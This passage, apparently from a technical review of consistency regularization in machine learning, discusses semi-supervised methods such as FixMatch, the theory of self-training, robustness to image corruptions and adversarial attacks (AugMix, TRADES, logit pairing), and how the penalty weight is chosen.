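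Both slight and strong perturbations were necessary. When Sohn and colleagues used only slight changes for both predictions, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to chance. When they computed the pseudo-labels from strongly distorted images, training diverged early.

### Confirmation bias

A model that supplies its own targets can reinforce its own mistakes. If it assigns a 96% probability to "cat" for a photograph of a dog, FixMatch accepts "cat" as the pseudo-label and trains the model to predict it for distorted versions too. Tarvainen and Valpola call this *confirmation bias*. They warn that if the consistency penalty has too much weight, it outweighs the penalty for misclassification, and the model stops learning anything new.

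In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) showed that networks trained naively on pseudo-labels overfit to incorrect ones, a problem known as confirmation bias. The researchers reduced it by blending pairs of images and including a minimum number of labelled examples in every batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that the bias is worse when labels are scarcer. Adding better pseudo-labels helped more at the start of training than later, which suggests that much of the damage happens early.

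When only one image per class is labelled, accuracy can depend heavily on which images are chosen. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch this way on CIFAR-10 and reached a median accuracy of 78% when the labelled images were the most typical of their class. With the least typical images, accuracy was 10%, which is chance level.

FixMatch's confidence threshold filters out some wrong pseudo-labels, but not those the model is confident about. Raising the threshold makes the accepted pseudo-labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them. The error was lowest at a threshold of 0.95, and a low threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points, so the quality of the pseudo-labels mattered more than their quantity. The threshold also delays the consistency penalty, because few predictions are confident early in training.

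### How wrong pseudo-labels can be corrected

Despite this risk, a model trained on pseudo-labels often becomes more accurate than the model that produced them. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, explain how this can happen. They call two inputs neighbours if their sets of permitted perturbations overlap. Their central assumption, *expansion*, is that any sufficiently small set V of inputs from class i has a larger neighbourhood N(V):

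P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{c · P_i(V), 1}, with c > 1.

Here P_i is the share of the class that a set contains. Suppose the pseudo-labels are wrong for 10% of dogs and c = 3. The neighbourhood of these dogs then contains at least 30% of all dogs, so at least 20% of all dogs are correctly labelled neighbours. A classifier that copied every wrong label would have to give many neighbouring dogs different labels. The consistency penalty would raise its loss for doing so, so the correctly labelled majority can lead the classifier to correct the errors.

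The proof also assumes *separation*, meaning that few neighbouring inputs belong to different classes. Under these assumptions, the classifier that best fits the pseudo-labels while staying consistent is highly accurate on the true labels. Without any labels, consistency can still recover the classes, though not their names, if the classifier must assign enough inputs to each class. This requirement prevents it from predicting the same class for every input.

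Expansion is a property of all the images that could occur. It does not hold within a training set, because the images there are too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues therefore tested whether it was plausible using pictures from an image generator, which let them search for neighbours outside the training set. The results support the assumption for generated pictures, but are only indirect evidence about real photographs. Their penalty counts an input as inconsistent if any permitted perturbation changes its label, whereas FixMatch samples perturbations at random.

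### Learning more of the features

*Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses which features the network learns. The analysis assumes that each class has two features, such as a car's wheels and its lights, and that either one is enough to identify the class. Most images contain both features, but a few contain essentially only one.

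Training on labels alone teaches the network only one of each class's two features, selected by chance. That feature is enough to classify every image that has both, so training does little to teach the network the other. On images with a single feature, the network is right only about half the time.

FixMatch begins in the same way. Once the network has learned one feature, it can give confident and correct pseudo-labels to unlabelled images that contain both features. A strong distortion sometimes removes the learned feature. To predict the pseudo-label from what remains, the network must learn the second feature, and its accuracy on single-feature images rises to nearly 100%. Similarly, in the two-feature model in the previous section, masking one feature while holding the clean prediction fixed increased the weight on the other.

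The proof covers a three-layer convolutional network with many classes and far more unlabelled than labelled images. It treats the slight perturbation as no change and assumes that the strong perturbation removes at most one of the two class features at a time.

To test the explanation, Li and colleagues changed FixMatch so that it blanks out the region that contributes most to the network's prediction, instead of a random square. They located this region with Grad-CAM, which scores the parts of an image by their influence on the prediction. On ImageNet with 100,000 labels, accuracy rose from 50.80% to 52.18%. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, the gain was about four points with a blanked square 4 pixels wide, but only half a point with one 16 pixels wide. This fits the explanation, since a large random square is likely to cover the known feature anyway.

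FixMatch also helped when the unlabelled images were the same as the labelled ones. With 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, accuracy rose from 63.48% to 67.94%, so extra images cannot explain the whole benefit. But training on labels alone used only slight perturbations, so some of the gain may come from the strong perturbations themselves.

Learning more features makes a model less dependent on any one of them. But neither the theory nor the penalty distinguishes stable features from spurious ones, so FixMatch could train a network to recognise cows by both their shape and the pasture behind them.

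A network can assign the same class to two versions of an image while representing them differently internally. Fan, Kukleva and Schiele (2021), in *Revisiting Consistency Regularization for Semi-Supervised Learning*, trained networks to give slightly and strongly perturbed versions of an image the same class. Training the networks to make their internal representations of the two versions more similar improved accuracy, but making them less similar improved it more. Networks trained in the second way also kept more information about an object's position and orientation.

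### Comparison with stronger baselines

Many of the early gains looked larger than they were because the baselines were weak. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* tuned each method, including training on labels alone, with 1,000 trials. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the Π-model lowered the error from 20.26% with labels alone to 16.37%, or by about 4 points instead of the 22 that Laine and Aila had reported.

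The usual tests were unrealistic in other ways. For house-number recognition, researchers often tuned their methods on about 7,000 labelled validation images while training on only 1,000 labels. Anyone with that many labels would use most of them for training. The unlabelled images also came from the same classes as the labelled ones, and performance could fall sharply when they did not. But Laine and Aila added 500,000 random images to CIFAR-100 and lowered the error from 26.30% to 23.62%. They had labels for all 50,000 original images, which may have protected the model from bad targets.

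The most important comparison was with pretraining. A network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels had an error of 12.09%, lower than the best semi-supervised method's 13.13%. Pretrained models have since become much stronger, and two studies from 2025 repeat the comparison with them.

*Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared semi-supervised methods with CLIP fine-tuned only on labelled images. On ImageNet, CLIP reached 74.03% accuracy with 2% of the labels, while FixMatch reached 71.46% with 10%. On the tiny images of CIFAR-10, with 250 labels each, FixMatch reached 94.93% and CLIP 90.10%. CLIP handles low-resolution images poorly because it must first enlarge them. The comparison shows which approach works better in practice, but it doesn't show whether consistency training improves a pretrained model, because the FixMatch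 networks were trained from scratch.

Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*. They started every method from CLIP or DINOv2, another pretrained image model, and chose tasks on which these models do poorly without fine-tuning, including counting objects and grading eye disease. They tuned the settings without labelled validation data. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over six datasets, each with two amounts of labels. LoRA and AdaptFormer fine-tune a small number of added parameters, and SoftMatch is a variant of FixMatch that replaces the fixed threshold with a gradual weighting.

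| Starting model and fine-tuning method | Labels only | FixMatch | SoftMatch | Self-training with several models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7 | 53.7 | 59.7 | 60.5 |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.6 | 53.7 | 56.3 | 61.0 |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0 | 47.6 | 50.2 | 61.2 |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6 | 47.7 | 48.5 | 61.5 |

FixMatch did worse on average than training on the labelled data alone in all four cases, and SoftMatch helped only with CLIP. The effects varied widely between tasks. With CLIP, LoRA and the larger number of labels, FixMatch raised accuracy on satellite images from 72.1% to 77.4% but lowered it on judging distances in street scenes from 64.3% to 52.6%.

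Unlabelled images still helped when used differently. For the last column, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained model with each method on the labelled images, averaged the four resulting models' votes on each unlabelled image, and trained a new model on these averages. This needed neither a confidence threshold nor a consistency penalty. *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Zero-shot Pseudolabels* (2025) also uses pretrained models to generate pseudo-labels. The gain seems to depend on combining models that make different mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues used pseudo-labels from a single fine-tuned model, average accuracy rose in two of the four cases and fell in the other two.

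## Does it protect models against noise and deliberate attack?

Even with plenty of labelled training data, a classifier can fail on a picture that differs only slightly from one it handles well. *Natural corruptions* are accidental changes from blur, sensor noise or compression, while an *adversarial perturbation* is a change an attacker chooses to cause an error. Consistency training can help with both, but only if its perturbations suit the threat. Most of the improvement on natural corruptions comes from more varied training pictures, and a smaller part comes from the penalty. To protect against attacks, training must search for the worst perturbation, and this protection lowers accuracy on clean pictures.

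### Noise and compression

A change that people can't see may still alter a prediction. Zheng and colleagues show two neighbouring video frames of a fox that look identical, yet a leading classifier of the time scored "fox" at 27% on one and 63% on the other. Their remedy, *stability training*, adds random noise to every pixel and penalises the difference between the clean and noisy predictions. They call the penalty a KL divergence, but their formula is the cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction. Unless training holds the clean prediction fixed, the penalty therefore also pushes that prediction towards certainty.

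Stability training computes the task loss only on clean pictures. Zheng and colleagues had found that training directly on noisy pictures made a network worse at its original task, ranking pictures by similarity. Its score fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 with moderate noise and 5,065 with twice as much. When they used noise only in the penalty, the score was 7,368, slightly higher than without noise.

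They then applied the method to an ImageNet classifier they had already trained, adjusting only its final layers. Accuracy barely changed on the original pictures, from 77.8% to 77.9%, but rose from 61.1% to 67.9% on heavily compressed copies. The training perturbation was random noise, so the benefit carried over to a distortion not used in training. Laermann and colleagues also found that stability training depends much less on its exact settings than augmentation does.

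### AugMix

Robustness doesn't always carry over in this way. Networks often memorise the particular distortions they train on, and training on some kinds of blur can fail to help with others. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, tried to prevent this by making the training perturbations more varied. For each picture, their program does the following:

1. Pick one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating or shifting the picture, and apply them in a row. Do this three times, starting from the original each time, to get three altered copies.
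2. Average the three copies pixel by pixel, using random weights.
3. Blend the result with the original picture, again using a random weight.

A long chain of operations can make a picture unrecognisable. Blending several short chains with the original adds variety while keeping the content visible.

The program runs this procedure twice to produce two mixed pictures. The penalty compares the prediction p on the original with the predictions q₁ and q₂ on the mixed pictures, using a three-way Jensen–Shannon divergence:

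JS(p, q₁, q₂) = ⅓ [KL(p ‖ M) + KL(q₁ ‖ M) + KL(q₂ ‖ M)], where M = ⅓(p + q₁ + q₂).

Suppose the model gives "dog" 95% on the original and 80% and 60% on the two mixed pictures. The average is 78.3% and the divergence is 0.065, out of a maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. According to *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), AugMix multiplies the divergence by a weight of 12. The weighted penalty is 0.78, about fifteen times the task loss of 0.051 on the original. Using one mixed picture in the penalty worked less well than using two, and adding a third helped little.

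The test applied 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog, snow and compression, at five strengths each. In earlier work, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the same corruptions raised the error of modern ImageNet classifiers from 22% to 64%. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded every overlapping operation from training, including changes to brightness and contrast, so that the corruptions would be new to the model at the test. The table gives the errors in per cent, with the CIFAR figures averaged over four networks.

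| Test pictures | Ordinary training | AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 55.6 | 38.3 |
| ImageNet, clean | 23.9 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet, corrupted (relative to an older network, AlexNet) | 80.6 | 68.4 |

AugMix more than halved the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images without raising the error on clean ones. On the corrupted images, it also reduced the typical gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy from 23.0 to 8.5 percentage points.

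To separate the effect of the penalty from that of the new pictures, Hendrycks and colleagues trained one type of network with different parts of the method. The table gives the network's error on corrupted pictures in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| One random chain of operations | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| One random chain, with penalty | 14.7 | 40.8 |
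| Mixed pictures | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Mixed pictures, with penalty (AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

On CIFAR-10, training on mixed pictures without the penalty accounted for 13.8 points of the 15.7-point drop in error, and on CIFAR-100 for 13.5 of 17.4. The penalty lowered the error in all four comparisons, by 1.9 to 3.9 points, but the choice of perturbations mattered more.

### Attacks and TRADES

Training against random noise gives almost no protection against an attacker. In the usual test, the attacker knows all the model's parameters and may change each pixel by up to a limit ε. A common limit is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, tried such an attack on a network they had trained on CIFAR-10 with stability training. The network classified 94.64% of the clean pictures correctly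 but only 0.15% of the attacked ones, because random noise rarely changes a picture in the direction that most harms the prediction.

Protection against attacks doesn't guarantee much protection against corruption either. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked pictures with their correct labels. It lowered the average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures only from 29.0% to 27.2%, and raised the error on clean pictures from 5.4% to 17.3%.

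Zhang and colleagues designed a method, TRADES, to control this loss of clean accuracy. They start by splitting the *robust error*, the share of pictures that the model gets wrong when an attacker may change them, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The *natural error* is the share of pictures that the model gets wrong without any attack. The *boundary error* is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change can push across a boundary between classes.

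Reducing one part can increase the other. For example, a line might be divided into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly has a natural error of zero, but an attacker who can move any point by ε can always push it into the next stripe, so the robust error is 100%. An attack can't change the output of a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%. If an attack is certain, the constant classifier is the better of the two.

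The boundary error is a count of pictures, which is hard to minimise directly. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that a smooth penalty on the largest difference between the clean and attacked predictions sets an upper limit on it. They extend the method to more classes without a full proof. With KL divergence as the measure of difference, the loss is

total loss = −ln p_y(x) + λ · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x+δ)),

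where y is the correct label and the maximum runs over all perturbations δ that change each pixel by at most ε. (The paper uses cross-entropy instead of KL in the penalty and writes the weight as 1/λ.) The first term reduces the natural error and the second the boundary error.

Training has to find the maximum anew for every picture at every update. On CIFAR-10, where ε was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8/255, the search works as follows:

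1. Add a tiny amount of random noise to the picture, so that the divergence has a slope to follow.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence with respect to each pixel, and move every pixel by 0.007 in the direction that increases the divergence.
3. Pull back any pixel that has moved more than 0.031 from its original value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the program has taken ten steps, then update the model using the final picture.

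The penalty resembles that of virtual adversarial training, but the search takes more steps and limits how much each pixel can change instead of the overall length of the perturbation. The extra steps add a lot of computation, and adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

The weight λ determines how much clean accuracy the developer gives up. The table shows the results, in per cent, for a medium-sized network on CIFAR-10.

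| Weight λ | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises accuracy under attack by only 6.0. The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, which are easier to classify, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the same range of λ, while accuracy under attack rose from 91.09% to 95.65%.

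With a larger network and λ = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 56.61% under attack. Ordinary adversarial training had reached 87.30% and 47.04%. The natural error of the TRADES network was therefore about 15% and its boundary error at least 28%, so most of its errors under attack were on pictures it classified correctly when unaltered.

### Adversarial logit pairing

The boundary error in this calculation is a lower bound, because a failed attack does not prove that no attack would succeed. Adversarial logit pairing is the best-known case in which consistency training seemed to work because the test was too weak. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed it as a defence for ImageNet classifiers. The method adds a penalty to adversarial training for the squared difference between the logits on a clean image and on its attacked version.

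Kannan and colleagues used *targeted* attacks, in which the attacker tries to make the model choose a particular wrong class. The attacks took at most ten steps and could change each pixel by up to 16/255. With adversarial training alone, the model classified 3.9% of the pictures correctly under attack. Adding logit pairing raised this to 27.9%, the best result reported on ImageNet at the time.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018) ran the same kind of attack on a publicly released model for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model chose the attacker's target class for 98.6% of the pictures. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, accuracy fell to 0.1%. Plots of the loss around individual pictures suggested that short attacks had failed because logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier.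 Attacks that followed the gradient then needed more steps, but still eventually caused an error. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence but said that their published figures came from different, unreleased models.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) ran a broader test in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They pointed out that Engstrom and colleagues had examined a single model, trained only on clean pictures, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended training on a mixture of clean and attacked pictures. Mosbach and colleagues therefore trained several combinations and attacked each with up to 400 steps from 100 random starting points. The table gives the percentage accuracy under their strongest attack. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

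| Pictures used for the task loss | CIFAR-10, no pairing | CIFAR-10, with pairing | Tiny ImageNet, no pairing | Tiny ImageNet, with pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.0 | 10.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Half attacked | 7.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 13.5 |
| All attacked | 6.7 | 6.4 | 16.3 | 16.5 |

Logit pairing may therefore protect models somewhat, but far less than the original ImageNet result suggested. When all the pictures were attacked, it made almost no difference. Mosbach and colleagues note that even the gains in the table might partly reflect a loss surface that is hard for attacks to search.

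A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Kannan and colleagues also tried a related penalty, *clean logit pairing*, which penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen pictures. These usually belong to different classes, so their predictions ought to differ. The method still appeared to protect a model trained on handwritten digits, which kept an accuracy of 62.4% under a standard attack of 40 steps. Mosbach and colleagues reduced this to 4.1% by using larger steps, more of them and 10,000 random starts, which showed that the penalty had made errors harder to find without removing them.

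A small consistency penalty shows only that the model is stable under the perturbations that the search found during training. A stronger search may find others that change the prediction. TRADES did better under a stronger search, since increasing the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered its accuracy only from 56.61% to 56.43%. One possible reason is that TRADES searches for the perturbation that maximises its own penalty, whereas logit pairing searches for one that produces a chosen wrong answer. None of the experiments above isolates the effect of this difference, and TRADES models can also appear more robust than they are. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that some training runs score much better against a standard gradient attack than against *AutoAttack*, a combination of four attacks that has become the usual benchmark. This happened more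 often with a low penalty weight, small batches or many classes.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training also suffers from *robust overfitting*, in which accuracy on attacked test pictures starts to fall partway through training while accuracy on attacked training pictures keeps rising. Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, added a consistency penalty to prevent this. They perturb a picture in two random ways, attack each version separately, and penalise the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions.

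They reason that an attack reveals which wrong class the model ranks as most likely. In 77% of successful attacks on one of their models, the model predicted the wrong class that it had ranked highest on the clean picture. Cropping or recolouring the picture should not change which wrong class ranks highest, so the penalty gives the model information that the label does not contain.

The table shows their results, in per cent, for a medium-sized network on CIFAR-10. The best accuracy comes from the saved copy of the network that did best against a short attack during training.

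| Training method | Best accuracy under AutoAttack | Final accuracy under AutoAttack | Final accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.63 | 40.43 | 84.57 |
| Adversarial training with consistency | 49.05 | 48.57 | 86.45 |
| TRADES | 49.32 | 46.32 | 82.87 |
| TRADES with consistency | 49.01 | 47.68 | 83.63 |

For adversarial training, the drop from the best result to the final one shrank from 7.2 points to 0.5, and clean accuracy rose. For TRADES, the final result improved by 1.4 points but the best result did not improve, so stopping training at the right moment would have worked equally well without the extra penalty.

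As with AugMix, most of the gain came from the more varied perturbations. The baselines only cropped and flipped images, whereas the consistency method also used a much wider set of changes. Against a 100-step attack, the model's accuracy at the end of adversarial training was 44.86%. The varied perturbations alone raised this to 55.18%, and the penalty added another 1.2 points, bringing it to 56.38%. The method also improved accuracy against kinds of attack that the model had not trained on. When the attacker could make large changes to a few pixels, the accuracy of TRADES rose from 29.58% to 48.32%, but Tack and colleagues did not test how much of this gain the varied perturbations would have produced alone.

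Penalising differences between two unattacked versions of a picture raised a robust model's clean accuracy from 85.41% to 88.01%, but lowered its accuracy under attack from 55.18% to 53.11%. When only one version was attacked, accuracy under attack fell to 53.20%. Adding a consistency penalty can therefore make a robust model less robust if either version is unattacked.

### The strongest robust classifiers

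Adversarial training is still the basis of the leading defences. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 adversarially trained models, all from 2024 or earlier, listed on RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of clean pictures correctly, and 75.28% when an attack can change each pixel by up to 8/255. The best TRADES network that Tack and colleagues trained reached 84.30% on clean pictures and 53.02% under AutoAttack. Better networks and training can therefore improve accuracy and robustness together, even if raising λ trades one for the other within a given setup.

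Robust models are still less accurate on clean images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model scores 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.5%. Differences between the networks can account for part of such a gap, so Bunzel also compared robust models with published results for the same type of network without adversarial training. The table gives averages, and its last column covers only the models for which he found an exact match: 41 on CIFAR-10, 10 on CIFAR-100 and all 30 on ImageNet.

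| Test | Permitted change per pixel | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 |

These losses are estimates, because the ordinary networks did not always have the same training data or schedule as the robust models. A few robust models matched or slightly exceeded the ordinary network that Bunzel paired them with.

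On ImageNet, strong robust classifiers combine adversarial training with large modern networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes three that were trained for 300 passes through the data with strong augmentation. Recent defences often add components to this approach. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes one that changes how strongly a network's internal units respond. For a small network on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy against a combination of attacks by 4.99 points, again with a modest loss on clean pictures.

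Consistency penalties are still used as one such component. *RegMix* (2025) adds KL divergences in both directions to adversarial training and reports better results against strong attacks. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP on attacked web pictures and their captions, then tests it on classification tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Extra penalties on the model's internal features and logits raised average accuracy under attack from 35.61% to 38.39%. The attacker could change each pixel by only 1/255, yet the model still misclassified most pictures.

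## How is the weight of the penalty chosen?

Developers usually choose a training setting by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. An example with an exact solution shows that this method can pick the worst value for the weight λ.

Suppose that two independent features, each with mean zero and variance one, determine a quantity y:

y = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂.

A linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the penalty is the squared change in its prediction when x₂ is replaced by zero. Averaged over the data, the total loss is

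(a₁ − w₁)² + (a₂ − w₂)² + λw₂².

The penalty does not involve w₁, so training sets w₁ = a₁. The loss is lowest in w₂ where its slope is zero, which gives

w₂ = a₂ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1 the model keeps half of its reliance on x₂, and with λ = 9 it keeps a tenth. The table gives the average squared error for a₂ = 0.5, both on data that resemble the training data and on data where the second feature has changed sign, so that y = a₁x₁ − a₂x₂.

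| λ | w₂ | Error on data like the training data | Error after the sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The third column gives the errors on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. Choosing λ to minimise these errors gives λ = 0, which is the worst choice if the sign flips, and collecting more such examples would not help.

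The best λ depends on how often the flip occurs. If it affects a share q of future cases, the average error is (1 − q)(a₂ − w₂)² + q(a₂ + w₂)². This is lowest at w₂ = a₂(1 − 2q), which corresponds to

λ = 2q / (1 − 2q).

A weight λ of 1 is right if the sign flips in 25% of cases, and a weight of 9 is right if it flips in 45%. From 50% upwards, no finite weight is large enough. Choosing λ means guessing how often the sign will flip, and if it never flips, any positive λ only adds error.

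The example assumes that training adjusts both predictions. If the clean prediction were fixed as the target, λ would have no effect on this model, because x₁ carries no information about x₂.

### Tuning for conditions that differ from training

The same problem arises in real networks. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) studied a related penalty on internal representations instead of predictions. Within each class, the penalty pulls together the average representations of two groups, such as blond men and blond women. They combined it with a method that gives extra weight to examples an earlier model got wrong. In one run with a penalty weight of 30, the saved copy of the model with the best overall accuracy misclassified every example in its worst group. The copy with the best worst-group accuracy scored 73.9% on that measure. Choosing the second copy requires held-out examples labelled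 with both class and group.

A developer who expects conditions to change can tune λ on labelled data from the new conditions or fix it in advance. Morales-Brotons, Chrysos and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Mile to Supervised Performance*, point out that methods for adapting a model to a new setting without labels often need labels from that setting for tuning. They also used a few such labels for training. They trained networks on computer-game images and 100 labelled photographs to label every pixel of real street scenes. Removing the consistency penalty lowered the overlap between predicted and true regions from 64.0% to 56.0%.

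They then used the same settings for three other pairs of synthetic and real datasets. With a thirtieth of the real labels, the networks came within two points of networks trained on all of them, or did better. A weight fixed in advance can therefore work on new data, although all these datasets showed street scenes.

### Why published weights are not comparable

The main image methods use quite different weights.

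| Method | Penalty | Usual weight |
|---|---|---|
| Π-model | Squared difference, averaged over classes | 100 × the labelled share of the data |
| Temporal ensembling | Squared difference, averaged over classes | 30 × the labelled share of the data |
| Virtual adversarial training | KL divergence after a worst-case step | 1 |
| Unsupervised Data Augmentation | Cross-entropy after a strong, realistic change | 1 |
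| FixMatch | Cross-entropy with a pseudo-label | 1 |
| AugMix | Three-way Jensen–Shannon divergence | 12 |
| TRADES | KL divergence after a worst-case attack | 6 |

For CIFAR-10 with 4,000 of the 50,000 training images labelled, the weights in the first two rows are 8 and 2.4. A weight of 8 or 12 does not necessarily mean a stronger penalty than a weight of 1, because the weights multiply different quantities.

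The choice of distance measure can change the size of the penalty severalfold. For the dog photograph in the first section, the KL divergence was 0.333 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.097, so the Jensen–Shannon penalty needs a weight of 3.4 to add as much to the loss as the KL penalty does with a weight of 1. With ten classes, averaging the squared differences instead of summing them divides the penalty by ten, so the Π-model's weight of 8 on the average is equivalent to a weight of 0.8 on the sum.

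Doubling the size of a small perturbation has the same effect as quadrupling λ. The mix of labelled and unlabelled images in each batch can also change the penalty's effective weight. FixMatch uses seven unlabelled images for every labelled one and averages the loss over each group separately. If it summed the losses instead, the unlabelled images would count seven times as much.

A penalty on internal representations also depends on their scale. Deng and colleagues note that doubling every feature and halving the final layer's weights quadruples the squared distance between two representations but leaves all the predictions unchanged. The same λ can therefore have different effects in two networks that make identical predictions.

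### How much the exact value matters

Even within one method, a sweep over λ is easy to misread. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested ten values of λ on CIFAR-100 in *A Mathematics Framework of Artificial Shifted Population Risk*. The table gives some of the errors in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| λ | Error |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 35.05 |
| 0.1 | 22.84 |
| 0.2 | 21.39 |
| 0.3 | 20.85 |
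| 0.5 | 20.22 |
| 0.7 | 20.52 |
| 0.9 | 20.86 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 21.21 |

The first row seems to show that a weak consistency penalty is disastrous, but the definition of the loss rules this out. Writing p for the probability of the correct label, x for the clean picture and x′ for the perturbed one, the loss is

−ln p(x) + λ · ln( p(x) / p(x′) ) = −(1 − λ) · ln p(x) − λ · ln p(x′).

This is a weighted average of the ordinary losses on the clean and perturbed pictures. With λ = 1 it is ordinary augmentation, and with λ near zero the network hardly trains on perturbed pictures at all. The error of 35.05% therefore shows how much a network loses without cropping, flipping and rotation. The experiment did not test a weak penalty added to full augmentation. (The paper's pseudocode prints the penalty with the opposite sign, which would reward mistakes on perturbed pictures, but the results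 fit the formula above.)

The exact weight matters little between λ = 0.3 and 0.9, where the error varies by only 0.64 points and the standard deviation between runs at a single value was as high as 0.40. The advantage of λ = 0.5 may also be slightly exaggerated, because the sweep measured errors on the test images themselves.

In a second experiment, Yang, Deng and colleagues trained networks on three styles of picture, such as photographs and cartoons, and tested them on a fourth. The average accuracy of a small network rose from 76.57% with ordinary training to 79.86%. This result calls for similar caution because they used accuracy on the test style to choose which saved copy of each network to report. A developer without labels for the new style could not do this.

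Tirsgaard, Fredsgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graphs via Ensemble Consensus*, also found that a wide range of weights works. They train several networks together and penalise each one for departing from the group's average prediction on the same input. The method doesn't perturb the input, which suits molecules because a small change to one can alter the property being predicted. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was nearly flat for weights above 1, with a slight peak near 6.

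The weight matters much more when the penalty conflicts with the task. In TRADES, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by almost ten points.

### Changing the weight during training

Early in training, a model's predictions are poor targets. Many methods therefore use a *ramp-up*, which starts λ near zero and raises it as the model improves. A common schedule, which Laine and Aila used, follows part of a bell curve:

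λ(s) = λ_max · exp( −5(1 − s/S)² ),

where s is the current training step and S is the step at which the ramp-up ends. The weight starts at 0.7% of its maximum and reaches 29% halfway through and 73% after three quarters.

In *Embracing Intra-Class Heterogeneity for Semi-Supervised Medical Image Segmentation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this schedule with a constant weight and a linear increase. Their networks outlined organs and tumours in scans, with labels for 5% of the training scans. All three schedules had a maximum weight of 1, and both ramp-ups continued throughout training. The table shows Dice scores, which measure overlap with the correct outline, with 100% being a perfect match.

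| Schedule | Average weight | Heart | Pancreas | Brain tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 | 84.90 | 54.35 | 78.53 |
| Linear | 0.50 | 85.60 | 57.64 | 79.50 |
| Gaussian (bell curve) | 0.40 | 86.91 | 59.01 | 80.10 |

The Gaussian schedule did best on all three datasets, but it also had the lowest average weight. Without a test of a constant weight of about 0.4, it is unclear how much of the gain came from delaying the penalty and how much from making it smaller. Some of the gain may also come from two other parts of the method that the schedule controlled, a loss that separates the classes' internal representations and the influence of unlabelled scans on those representations.

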